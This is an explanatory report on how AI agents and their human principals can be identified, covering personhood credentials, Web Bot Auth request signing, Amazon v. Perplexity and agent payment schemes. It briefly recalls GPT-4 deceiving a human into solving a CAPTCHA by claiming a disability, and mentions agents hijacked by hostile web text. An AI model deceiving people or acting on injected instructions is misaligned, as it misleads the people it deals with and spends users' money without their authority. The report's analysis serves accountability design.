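A registry that can trace every agent may still let one person register five hundred of them. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to limit this. A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person, and each issuer gives a person at most one. The issuer might check an identity document, scan a body part such as the iris, or rely on other people to vouch for the applicant.

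The holder then uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. A website learns that the visitor holds a valid credential and, if the visitor agrees, that nobody has used this credential there before. Each website sees a different pseudonym, as in the workshop's design. But the issuer cannot trace how people use their credentials, even if it works with the websites.

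This protects Maria's privacy better but leaves a cheated shop with less recourse. The shop can suspend her credential so she can't return under a new name, but it can't find out who she is. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that suing a principal requires somebody to identify them, which a personhood credential alone doesn't allow.

They would let people use these credentials to vouch for their agents, so a service could see that several agents have the same principal without learning the principal's name. The reseller described earlier sends five hundred agents after ten promotional airline seats. If the airline allows one seat per credential, his agents get one seat in total. Under the workshop's design, they might have five hundred unrelated identifiers. The registry could fix this by hashing the principal's record number as well as the agent's, which would give the airline a second code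 shared by all of the reseller's agents.

The limit is looser in practice because Adler and colleagues want several issuers, partly to stop any one of them from becoming too powerful. If the airline accepts four issuers, the reseller can get four seats by himself and needs only two accomplices to take all ten, though this is still far harder than starting ten agents.

A limit per human is harder to enforce when the principal is a company. Personhood credentials are for human beings, but a principal in the workshop's design can be any legal person, and one human can own many companies. SpruceID points out that financial regulation already requires institutions to find the people who own or control a company. A registry would have to do the same before it could enforce the limit.

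### A product that ties agents to humans

World, a cryptocurrency project that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, already sells something close to this idea to developers.

Its toolkit, AgentKit, came out in beta in March 2026. According to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, which draws on a company press release, a person World has verified can delegate their World ID to an agent. The agent can then prove that a unique human backs it, without revealing who.

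*World AgentKit Explained* (Niels, 2026) describes a design in which the developer enters the address of an agent's digital wallet in AgentBook, a registry on a blockchain. The registry links all of one person's agents to the same anonymous human, so a website can apply one limit to all of them together. A public registry of this kind could reduce privacy by letting outsiders see which wallets belong to the same person.

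World later opened AgentKit to individuals. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that a user needs a verified World ID, the World App and a supported agent, such as Claude Code or Codex. The user then generates an API key for calling online services and links the agent. API keys are usually bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, so a user could probably give the key to somebody else's agent. That agent would still appear to the website to be backed by a verified human, but it would count towards the limit of the user who lent the key.

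### Whom the design would stop

The workshop's design does not require agents to register or shops to check their registration, whereas licence plates are useful largely because the police stop cars without them. One reader, commenting on the article at AI Frontiers, objected that it assumes agents will present their credentials voluntarily, which is a fair criticism of the design as a defence against fraudsters.

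Adler and colleagues give a reason to think that a voluntary scheme could still work. If honest principals can easily show that they are behind their agents, most will do so, and services will grow suspicious of agents whose principals don't. The argument depends on most honest agents having credentials. While many of them don't, a shop that refuses unregistered agents mainly loses customers, possibly to competitors. Banks, and companies that rent out AI chips, have more to lose from a bad customer, so they seem more likely to require registration. Hadfield and colleagues suggest restricting agents' access to payment systems and cryptocurrency.

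The registry also has to verify principals well, and remote checks are getting easier to fool. Adler and colleagues warn that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of a person holding a supposed driving licence, and that criminals can buy photographs of real people holding their passports. Checking documents in person would help but would make registration slower and more expensive for everyone.

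Even a perfect identity check doesn't prevent a person from lending their name. Someone could pay a student €50 to register as the principal of an agent that the student never sees. The registry would have a real passport on file, but a court order would lead to the student, who might have no money and no idea who had paid. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever services let people use a credential without limit, with people verifying accounts and then handing them to AI systems. They recommend that credentials expire or that holders regularly prove their identity again, which works better against theft than against a willing lender.

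Limits per person make large frauds harder. If a service accepts four issuers and allows one account per credential, somebody who wants a thousand accounts needs at least 250 people. But an agent with no principal may need only one bank account, and therefore one person willing to lend a name. It might not have to tell that person it is an AI. Adler and colleagues recall that GPT-4, during testing, got a human to solve a CAPTCHA for it by pretending to have a disability.

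## Web Bot Auth: signing the requests that bots send

Web Bot Auth doesn't require checking a passport for every agent, which would be slow and expensive. The operator publishes a public key on a website, the agent signs its requests with the matching private key, and any site the agent visits can check the signatures. No one has to register or say who the principal is.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the scheme as a draft standard for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. The draft covers all bots, from search crawlers to AI agents. Its main aim is to let a website recognize a party it has dealt with before. Signing must also be simple for both sides and work between an agent and a site that have had no previous contact.

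### Why user-agent strings and IP lists fail

Web requests normally include a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser or bot. Anyone can send any string, so a scraper can use the name of a well-known search engine. Many agents browse with Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is built on, and some websites display properly only if the string names a browser they recognise. An agent that gives its own name instead may therefore get a page that doesn't work.

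Websites can also check the IP address a request comes from. Some operators publish a list of the addresses their bots use, and a site can ignore requests that use the bot's name but come from other addresses. But many agents run on rented computers, and the cloud company owns their addresses and publishes them as its own. When the agent's operator publishes some of the same addresses, it has little to show that it is the one renting them. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and the block may have a bad reputation from its last owner.

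A third method is for the agent to share a secret with each website. This can work for a few business partners. But an agent that might visit any site would need an arrangement with every site, and if the secret leaked, its operator would have to contact them all to replace it.

### The key directory

Suppose the travel firm that runs the booking agent owns the domain farefinder.example. The firm generates a key pair and keeps the signing key on its servers. It puts the public key in a file called the key directory, at a location on its website that the draft reserves for that file.

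The directory can give the start and end dates of each key's validity. In the draft's example, a key is valid for 30 days. The web server also sets how long visitors may reuse their copy of the directory before fetching a new one, which is one day in the example.

The directory's address is the agent's identifier. An airline can log this identifier, cap the agent's requests or block them, as it would with an IP address today. Farefinder can replace its keys without losing its reputation because its identifier stays the same. It adds the new key to the directory and removes the old one after a while.

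### One signed request

The agent now asks the airline for its fares to Oslo. The names below are invented, and the other values come from the draft's example, which shortens the fingerprint and the signature.

| Part of the request | Value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Method and path | GET /fares/oslo | The agent wants to read this page |
| Host | airline.example | The site it is contacting |
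| Signature-Agent | farefinder.example | Where the airline can find the public key (the real header gives a full secure web address) |
| Signature-Input: covered parts | "@authority", "signature-agent" | The signature covers the site's name and the header above |
| Signature-Input: created | 1700000000 | The time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970: 22:13:20 UTC on 14 November 2023 |
| Signature-Input: expires | 1700011111 | The signature lapses 3 hours, 5 minutes and 11 seconds later |
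| Signature-Input: keyid | ba3e64== | A fingerprint of the public key, so the airline knows which one to use |
| Signature-Input: tag | web-bot-auth | The signature belongs to this scheme |
| Signature | abc== | The signature itself |

Web Bot Auth therefore uses three headers, the labelled lines that accompany a web request: Signature-Agent, Signature-Input and Signature. The agent's software produces the signature by signing a short text that contains the site's name, the directory's address and the details in Signature-Input. This text doesn't include the request's method or path, so the signature would still be valid if somebody changed "/fares/oslo" to another page.

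The draft requires a signature to cover at least the site's name or the full address of the page. It recommends, but does not require, that the signature also cover the request's method and path.

### The airline's checks

When the request arrives, the airline, or a company that filters traffic for it, goes through four steps.

1. It reads the three headers. If they are malformed, it may reject the request with an error.
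2. It looks at the tag and the dates to see whether this is a Web Bot Auth signature that is still current.
3. It finds the key that Farefinder publishes under that fingerprint. If it has no copy of the directory, it fetches one. It must not follow a redirect to some other address.
4. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, and checks the signature against the public key.

A request is verified if its signature passes the check and invalid if it fails. If the airline can't finish the check, perhaps because Farefinder's website is down, the request is "unverified". Meunier and Major advise sites to keep this outcome separate from the other two, since a broken web server doesn't make an agent trustworthy or fraudulent.

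A careless version of step 3 would let an impostor through. A fraudster could publish his own key at bargains.example and send the airline a signed request that correctly names that address, so that the airline saves his key. He could then send a second request that names farefinder.example but is signed with the same key. If the airline searches its saved keys by fingerprint alone, it will find his key, accept the signature and credit the request to Farefinder. Farefinder could not notice, because the airline never fetches its directory. The draft therefore requires sites to store each key with the address it came from.

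Fetching the directory is also risky because a stranger chose the address. An attacker could give the address of a computer inside the airline's own network, or of a file large enough to overload the server. Sites should refuse internal addresses, limit the file size and give up if the response takes too long.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody who holds a key published at a certain address signed the covered parts of the request. In the draft's words, it "says nothing about who operates the Agent". It also doesn't show that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorised the request.

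A fraudster could buy a domain for perhaps ten dollars, publish a key there and pass every check. He may not need a domain, because the draft also lets agents keep their keys in a file elsewhere on the web, including on somebody else's website. Police could ask the company that sold him the domain who paid for it, but the answer would not identify him if he had used a false name and a stolen card.

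The draft also acknowledges that an agent can abandon one address and set up another. It is meant for honest agents that want sites to recognise them. If the airline bans farefinder.example, the operator can return the same afternoon as cheapseats.example. The operator could also use hundreds of addresses at once, since each subdomain can have its own directory. The draft rules out only the easiest trick, adding different search terms to the end of one address so that each version counts as a new identity.

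These limits matter less if the airline gives new addresses no special treatment. An address with two years of good behavior is valuable to its operator, and a new one has no record. Web Bot Auth can therefore protect a good reputation from impostors, but it can't stop an operator from escaping a bad one by switching to a new address.

The reputation belongs to the operator, not the principal. If a million travellers use Farefinder, their agents may all arrive under the same address. The airline can't use the signature to ban one traveller who cheats, and blocking the address would shut out everyone else. This is partly deliberate. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person would make that person easy to track, and suggest that keys represent a company or a role instead. Maria would have more privacy this way than with her own identifier, but a shop she had cheated would have to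 ask the operator who she was, and the operator might not know.

All websites see the same address, so they could share reports about a bad agent, which is difficult with the pairwise pseudonyms in the August workshop's design. But the protocol has no channel for sharing them, so each site judges farefinder.example separately unless somebody else collects the complaints.

The draft also doesn't cover delegation. In one of its examples, an agent fetches a page through a remote browser run by another company. Both sign the request, and the browser's signature also covers the agent's. The website can then tell that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature on it, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it, let alone that a person had authorised either of them. To check Maria's $200 limit, a shop would also need something like the delegation tokens.

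An unsigned request could come from a person with an ordinary browser, an old crawler that nobody has updated, or an agent that is hiding. Meunier and Major write that a site which sees no signature "has learned nothing about the sender", and that the draft gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. This is fair to people who browse the web themselves, since they don't sign their requests. It also means that an anonymous agent loses nothing under the draft by leaving out the signature headers.

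### When somebody steals the key

Suppose the airline downloads Farefinder's directory at 9:00 on Monday, and the server's instructions allow the airline to reuse that copy for 86,400 seconds (24 hours). At 9:10 a thief copies Farefinder's signing key. Farefinder notices unusually quickly, at 9:30, and immediately removes the key from its directory.

The thief can still impersonate Farefinder at the airline until 9:00 on Tuesday, 23 and a half hours after the key's removal, because the airline checks his signatures against its saved copy of the directory. If the airline had downloaded it a moment before the removal, he would have had the full 24 hours. Other sites downloaded their copies at other times, so the key stops working at a different time on each site.

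The draft has no revocation mechanism to speed this up. Farefinder can't send sites an urgent message through the protocol, and may not know which of them have a copy. Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only measure that works faster. Short lifetimes help if a thief has captured a signature, but they don't seem to help much if he has the key, because he can sign new requests with new dates.

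Farefinder could tell sites to keep their copies for a shorter time, such as five minutes. A removed key would then normally stop working within five minutes, but a busy site would have to fetch the directory up to 288 times a day instead of once. If Farefinder's server failed, a site without a saved copy couldn't verify Farefinder's agents.

The draft forbids sites from discarding their saved keys just because the directory has stopped responding, since a single outage would then cancel an operator's keys everywhere. A thief who has stolen Farefinder's key might exploit this rule by flooding its server with traffic. Sites that couldn't reach the directory might then go on accepting the stolen key for more than a day, depending on how they treat an expired copy.

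All of this assumes that Farefinder notices the theft. If that takes a week, the thief can use the key for that week and up to a day longer. Replacing keys regularly limits how long a stolen key works, but with 30-day keys that can still be weeks. The section on stolen credentials covers how long real thefts have gone unnoticed.

### Reusing a signature without the key

A thief who sees one signed request may not need the key. The signature in the table covers only the site's name and the directory's address, so until it expires, he can attach it to a request for any page at airline.example. He can also change the method from GET, which reads a page, to POST, which submits information, and write whatever he likes in the body. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours, so if an agent follows that advice but covers only the minimum, he could reuse its signature for up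 to a day.

Encryption keeps most outsiders from seeing the request on its way. The request is more likely to leak at either end, for example through a log file, or through a company that relays the traffic in between. A proxy (a server that handles requests on a website's behalf) also sees the signatures, so the draft says it should not reuse them elsewhere.

The copied signature would give the thief Farefinder's standing with the airline. That might get him past a CAPTCHA or let him make thousands of requests that the airline would otherwise block, and Farefinder would get the blame. The signature wouldn't by itself let him buy a ticket with the traveller's money, since he would still need to get into her account.

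An agent can limit what a thief can do with a stolen signature by signing more of the request. If it signs the method and path, the thief can only ask for the Oslo fares again. To protect the body, the agent has to add a hash of it and sign that too. The draft doesn't require this, because most automated requests have no body and an agent would have to hold each body in memory to compute the hash.

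The airline can also require every signature to contain a one-off number, called a nonce, and refuse any number it has already seen. All of its servers then need to share an up-to-date record of used numbers, or the thief could use the same signature once at each server. The draft leaves this to the sites. A site that wants stronger signatures can refuse a request and tell the agent what to sign, and the agent can try again.

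To save work, some sites will prefer to check one signature and then give the agent a session token, as they do for people who log in. This reintroduces the bearer token, and if the token outlasts the signature, a thief who copies it can use it for longer than he could have used a copied signature.

Several sample signatures in the draft cover only the minimum and are valid for 36,500 days, about 100 years, so that programmers can keep testing their software with them. The draft warns readers not to copy these settings. It also tells operators not to ask users to paste long-lived signatures into other companies' tools, because such a signature works like a password.

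An operator with a trusted address could also deliberately sign requests for anyone who pays, without handing over its key. These requests would look the same to the airline as the operator's own. If the customers misbehaved, the operator would eventually lose its reputation, so this is probably more attractive to an operator that plans to close soon.

### Agent cards and registries

A directory gives a site a key and an address but almost no information about the agent. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes adding an agent card, a small file in which an operator describes its bot. Kirazci works at Amazon, and Guerreiro and Meunier work at Cloudflare.

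The card can give the bot's name, a contact address, a page about what it does and the location of its keys. It can also show whether a user triggers the requests or the bot crawls the web by itself, what happens to the data and how many requests to expect. Another field can list which instructions the bot follows in robots.txt, the file where a site lists the pages it doesn't want bots to visit. The sample card describes a bot that looks for cat pictures and makes ten requests a second on average and at most a hundred.

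Nearly all of this is optional. A card needs at least one entry, and a card that a site looks up by the card's own address must repeat that address. Cards have no entry for the operator's legal name or for the principal, and the proposal doesn't require anyone to check what the operator writes, so a fraudster could write anything. An honest operator's card would save the airline some time, since it would know whom to email about a bot that was overloading its servers.

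A registry, in this proposal, is a list of the addresses of agent cards. Anyone can publish one, for example on the code-sharing site GitHub. The value of an entry therefore depends on how carefully the list's owner vets agents. One owner might check company records before adding an agent, while another might add whatever arrives by email. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious actors may list properties that aren't theirs, and require software to verify signatures where a card or list has them.

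Registries could partly make up for the lack of revocation. When the owner of a list removes an entry, it can notify subscribed sites, which then download the list again. This could be much faster than waiting a day for a saved copy to expire. But sites have to arrange the notices with each registry in advance, and a notice that an agent has left the list doesn't remove the agent's key from the sites' saved copies.

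The proposal is less mature than the signing draft. The privacy section in the proposal's June 2026 version opened with the word "TODO" and gave advice only about access logs. The proposal was intended as an informational document, not a standard, and the June version was due to expire on 12 December 2026.

### Progress and adoption

Meunier published *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*, an early version of the signing draft, in spring 2025. The IETF set up a working group that October. According to the group's history in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, it had until 30 April 2026 to send the IETF's steering group two standards for approval, one for authentication and one for describing bots. It had until 31 August to send advice on how to run the system.

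The working group adopted the draft authentication standard on 1 September 2026, four months after it was due to go to the steering group, which had not yet received it. Drafts lapse after six months unless somebody updates them, so this version lasts until 5 March 2027. The working group may also change it before approval. Earlier versions put the directory's address in a simpler format that some agents still send, and the new draft lets sites accept both formats.

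Companies are already using Web Bot Auth, although the standard isn't finished. OpenAI began signing the requests of its ChatGPT agent in 2025, and Cloudflare checks signatures for websites that use its network. Visa uses signed requests to help shops recognise shopping agents, as the section on payments explains. Smaller developers can use free software in languages including Python, PHP, Ruby and Rust, and Cloudflare runs a public test server.

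Most traffic is still unsigned, according to Meunier and Major, who give no percentage. While this is the case, a site that rejected unsigned requests would lose most of its visitors, nearly all of them human. Sites that want to exclude anonymous agents would first have to tell them apart from people, and signatures don't help with that. Meunier and Major expect sites to keep using IP addresses and reputation systems alongside signatures for some time.

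### Will large companies become gatekeepers?

A few companies, including Cloudflare, run the proxies between a large part of the web and its visitors. Cloudflare employees helped to write both drafts. A website can check signatures itself, but the draft also allows a proxy to check them and pass on the result. Many small websites would probably keep their proxy's default settings. If a large proxy company slowed down unsigned bots, or favoured agents on its own list, a student with a new research crawler might have to apply to that company before she could read much of the web. A company that also sold its own agents or charged for access would have a reason to make applying difficult.

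An early *DRAFT Charter* for the working group said the design should not introduce new "choke points" around the identity of software that isn't a browser, and asked for particular attention to barriers facing new bots. The milder approved text, on the IETF website, says the group will consider the burden on bots and websites, "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks".

One reply is that the protocol itself lets the student publish a key without a licence, a fee or any company's approval, and lets any website check it. IP lists are arguably worse for her, because a large company can afford its own block of addresses and she can't. If one registry unfairly excludes her, somebody can start another. The draft also gives sites no reason to penalise her for leaving her requests unsigned.

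These are good answers to the charge that Web Bot Auth requires a gatekeeper, but it may still end up with one. The draft lets each site decide how to treat signed and unsigned requests, and a rival registry does little for the student if the big proxy companies don't use it. Signatures may even make it easier to exclude agents. A site that wants to keep out a competitor's agent currently has to detect it, and may block real customers by mistake. If the agent signs every request, the site can block it with one line of configuration.

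This worry conflicts with the hope that signatures will hinder anonymous agents. Browser warnings helped HTTPS to spread, and they worked because a few companies made most of the browsers. A few powerful companies will probably have to insist on signing in much the same way before it becomes a condition of entry. If nobody has that power, signing will remain an optional convenience for agents that are willing to identify themselves.

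### Amazon v. Perplexity

A lawsuit in California has tested whether a website can make an agent identify itself. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop for the user. In October 2025 Amazon demanded in a letter that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and identify its agents. According to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet*, Perplexity answered that Comet acts for users who have given it access to their accounts, and so inherits their permissions.

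Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar California law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant had entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet had used users' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. The order never took effect, because the courts suspended it while Perplexity appealed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, backed Perplexity in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*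 (2026), together with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and three other organisations.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, reversed the order. The anti-hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer, and the judges held that the user was the one accessing Amazon. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) quotes them calling the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes".

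Their reasoning depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The user's browser then contacts Amazon and, on the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon directly. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* adds that the judges worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal liability and limited the decision to the facts of the case.

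Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep Comet out and left in place an opinion saying that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then amended its complaint. It now accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did, according to Constantin (2026), *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. On 1 December, a federal judge dismissed some of the amended claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to Eslinger (2026), *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers sometimes contact it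 directly, the August reasoning may not protect Perplexity in those cases.

None of these rulings creates a general duty for an agent to identify itself. The August decision was about who accesses a computer, and it left Amazon free to sue for breach of contract or on other grounds. A shop can therefore use its terms to require agents to identify themselves and try to enforce that requirement, but the courts have not yet decided whether this would work against Perplexity. The decision also doesn't force Amazon to let agents in, and in September Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI, from its store. Agent makers will have noticed that a shop may refuse to serve an agent that identifies itself honestly.

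Web Bot Auth would also be hard to apply to Comet, Perplexity's browser. Its requests come from the customer's own computer, so a site can't identify them from a list of IP addresses. If Perplexity put a signing key in every copy of the browser, users could extract it and sign whatever they liked. Perplexity could instead keep the key on its servers and sign each request there, which would add some delay, but it would only do so if it wanted Amazon to recognise the agent.

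Amazon knew whom to sue. If an agent with no known operator used a customer's account through an ordinary browser, Amazon would have nobody to seek a court order against and could act only on what its own systems detected.

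## Know-your-agent checks in payments

When an agent reaches the checkout, the shop wants to know whether it is authorized to spend the customer's money, and who will cover the loss if it isn't. A signed request doesn't establish either. Payment and identity companies offer checks that go beyond a signature, most of them called "know your agent" (KYA).

Know-your-agent (KYA) checks are in demand largely because legitimate agents' payments fail. Fraud systems flag customers who shop at all hours and instantly retry a declined payment, and agents do both. PYMNTS's *Sumsub Adds AI Agent Verification to Know Your Agent Framework* (2026) explains that a card issuer that can't tell an agent from a bot attack will reasonably decline more payments. KYA is therefore mainly a way to get legitimate agents approved. Whether it also stops anonymous agents depends on what the check covers.

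### What companies mean by it

By early 2026, payment companies were using "know your agent" (KYA) to mean checks on an AI agent's identity and permissions, by analogy with "know your customer" (KYC). The phrase used to be advice about estate agents, according to Biometric Update's *KYA emerges as essential tool to ensure agentic AI is trustworthy* (2026).

The companies that sell KYA disagree about whom to check. Trulioo, an identity-verification company, puts KYA after KYC and "know your business" checks, which confirm that a customer or company exists. KYA then confirms that the agent is acting for one of them, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce Pushes ‘Know Your Human’ Into Verification Processes*. Sumsub, a competitor, largely ignores the agent and verifies the human behind it. Its tool checks for signs of automation and, when the risk seems high, prompts a liveness test, in which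 a person shows their face to a camera.

A shop that buys "KYA" could therefore get very different protection depending on the vendor. An agent with a valid key and an unknown owner might pass a check on its credentials, but it would have no person to complete Sumsub's on-camera check.

Trulioo and PYMNTS surveyed 350 companies and reported that gaps in digital identity systems cost them an average of 3.1% of annual revenue. That figure covers all kinds of fraud, misidentification and compliance failure, so it is weak evidence about agents. Trulioo also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells products meant to close those gaps.

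### Is KYA a legal requirement?

As of December 2026, no financial regulator appears to have made KYA compulsory. *Know Your Agent*, an anonymous guide for compliance staff, promotes the idea but says it is "not yet a mandated regulatory standard", and the official texts support this.

Britain has gone furthest towards endorsing the term. HM Treasury's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), written by the Treasury's independent "AI champions", recommends KYA protocols as part of a "trust framework" for payments by agents. Under the plan, industry would develop the standards first, with legislation where appropriate. In July, HM Treasury accepted the recommendations addressed to government. This commits ministers to some work but doesn't oblige any bank or shop to check an agent.

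HM Treasury's *Modernising payment services regulation*, a consultation from the same month, asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need updating for agents. Firms had until 6 October to reply, according to Linklaters' *UK to future-proof payment services*.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, also published a proposal in July. It covers what agents may do, how firms assess each action beforehand, and which records firms keep. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that the proposal is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* finds that US payment law does not specifically address agents. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary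 Fund that gives the authors' own views, lists KYA among the "regulatory blind spots".

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules still apply to the person who opens the account, and a card network can demand more by contract. Visa requires companies that let users pay through agents to register with it, verify the user's instructions, enforce the user's limits and keep records. Companies must meet these requirements to offer Visa payments, but they are private rules that apply only on Visa's network.

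### One purchase through Visa's scheme

Visa developed its Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare and launched it in October 2025. Suppose Maria asks a shopping agent from a company called Pagefinder to buy $140 of books with her Visa card.

Visa must approve the agent before the agent can take part. Pagefinder applies to a programme called Visa Intelligent Commerce, and the agent gets a signing key if it passes Visa's vetting. It is hard to judge how strict the vetting is. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that Visa gave no specific criteria at the launch, and would not reveal how many agents it had approved or how long approval took. Visa also didn't say whether it charges for approval.

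When the agent visits the bookshop, it signs its requests much as it would under Web Bot Auth. It can include three kinds of information.

| Information | What the bookshop might receive |
|---|---|
| Agent intent | The agent wants details of a particular book, or wants to buy it |
| Consumer recognition | Maria's loyalty number, or a sign that she has shopped there before |
| Payment information (optional) | A substitute card number for the checkout |

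Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* instructs merchants to check the signature. The bookshop, or a company that filters its traffic, does this and also looks for the agent in Visa's registry, which Finextra's *The role of Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol in agentic commerce* compares to the guest list at a door. A fraudster can pass a Web Bot Auth check by publishing a key on a ten-dollar domain, but that doesn't put him in Visa's registry.

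The payment itself then goes to Maria's bank, which can approve or decline it as usual.

According to Visa, a valid signature shows a shop that the agent is genuine and that the customer has authorised it. The first claim is reasonable if Visa vets carefully. The second needs more evidence, because the signature shows only that an approved agent claims to have permission. An agent hijacked by hostile text on a web page may sign a request for a $900 atlas with the same key. The bookshop has to rely on Pagefinder having recorded what Maria asked for and enforced her limits.

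Visa also becomes a gatekeeper. VentureBeat points out that Visa could favour large technology companies over start-ups, or face pressure to exclude a competitor's agent. Web Bot Auth raises the same worry about proxy companies, but Visa's scheme has an official list from the start.

### Who bears the loss

US law distinguishes between a thief who uses Maria's card and an agent she authorised that made a mistake. The table combines the accounts in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* and Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier*.

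| What went wrong | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief paid with Maria's card | If she reports it properly, she typically loses no more than $50 | If she reports it properly, she loses up to $500 |
| Maria's own agent exceeded her instructions | The payment arguably counts as authorised, but she can dispute goods she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed | The law presumes that she authorised the payment, because she gave the agent her credentials |

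In the first case, Maria's bank usually refunds her and may then pass the loss to the bookshop through a chargeback, which reverses the payment. The bookshop can contest the chargeback if it has enough evidence that the payment was properly authorised and authenticated, but it is unclear what evidence would be enough when an agent placed the order. The bookshop will also normally bear the loss if Maria successfully disputes a credit-card purchase because the agent bought the wrong books.

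With a debit card, she may have to pursue Pagefinder for exceeding its authority. The law on this is unsettled, and Pagefinder could face her claim even if it followed all of Visa's rules. Companies have less protection than consumers. If a firm and its bank have agreed a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the firm generally has to honour the payment even if nobody authorised it.

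When Visa launched the protocol, it had not published detailed guidance on disputes over agents' purchases. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* lists American Express's April 2026 purchase protection for agents as the first from a card scheme. Liability may matter more to shops than any technical feature, and Trulioo's chief product officer called it "the big sticking point" for these transactions.

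British rules raise a different difficulty because they generally require a payer to prove their identity in two independent ways, such as a password and a phone, and to know the amount and the recipient. If Maria gives her fingerprint on Monday and her agent chooses the shop on Thursday, she didn't know the recipient when she gave it, so the payment doesn't meet the requirements unless the rules treat her earlier approval as sufficient. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* suggests possible solutions, all of which rely on authentication that a person gave earlier. One is an existing exemption for shops that the customer has marked as trusted.

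### Mastercard's tokens and Google's mandates

Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, also depends on approved agents, but its main tool is the token. A payment token stands in for a card number, and the network can restrict it to one shop, device or channel. Agent Pay ties the token to a particular agent as well. If somebody steals Maria's token from Pagefinder, it should be much harder to use than her card number, because the network can reject a payment that doesn't come from Pagefinder's agent.

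Agent Pay is already in use, but how widely is unclear. *UK Chancellor Reeves Announces Agentic Payments, Mastercard's Product Arrives in August* reports Mastercard's claims that it completed Europe's first live payment by an AI agent in 2026, with Santander, and that by June every European card issuer was enabled for Agent Pay. An enabled issuer can process such payments but may have processed few. techUK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan and the Mansion House agenda 2026* (2026) says Mastercard chose Britain for the first European launch of its new agent payment tools.

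Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) focuses on what the user authorised. Its central record is the mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the agent may buy. The version Google published in September 2025 handles two situations differently.

If Maria is present at the checkout, she sees the basket and signs a cart mandate for exactly those books at that price. If she is away, she signs an intent mandate beforehand, which might allow the agent to spend up to $200 on novels by a certain author before Sunday. The agent presents this mandate when it finds something suitable. A separate payment mandate can show the bank and card network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. According to AP2's website, the first version of the protocol concentrated on cards and other "pull" payments, in which the shop collects the money from the customer's account.

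A cart mandate is strong evidence of what the customer agreed to buy. If Maria signed for three named books at $140, she will struggle to argue that she wanted others. An intent mandate proves less, because the agent still chooses what to buy. Mondaq's *Who Said 'Buy'?* describes a hypothetical customer who asks for the best deal on running shoes and gets a pair she would never have picked. Even a perfect record of her request wouldn't show whether the purchase complied with it.

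The mandate also depends on Maria keeping control of her signing key. A thief who controls the phone that signs for her can produce validly signed mandates, and the shop will have strong evidence that she authorised the thief's purchases.

The three schemes can work together, since they record different things.

| Scheme | Main record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | A request signed by the agent | Visa has approved this agent |
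| Mastercard Agent Pay | A token tied to the agent | This agent may use this card |
| Google AP2 | A mandate signed by the user | The user allowed this purchase, or this kind of purchase |

Visa told VentureBeat that it was working with Google, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe on compatibility. A year later, *Who Said ‘Buy’?* still treated common standards for agent identity and records of intent as an open question.

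### ERC-8004: a register anyone can join

The card schemes admit only agents that a company has approved. ERC-8004, a standard for the blockchain Ethereum and compatible networks, has no company that approves agents. On these networks, many computers keep a shared record that no single operator controls. The standard launched on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026.

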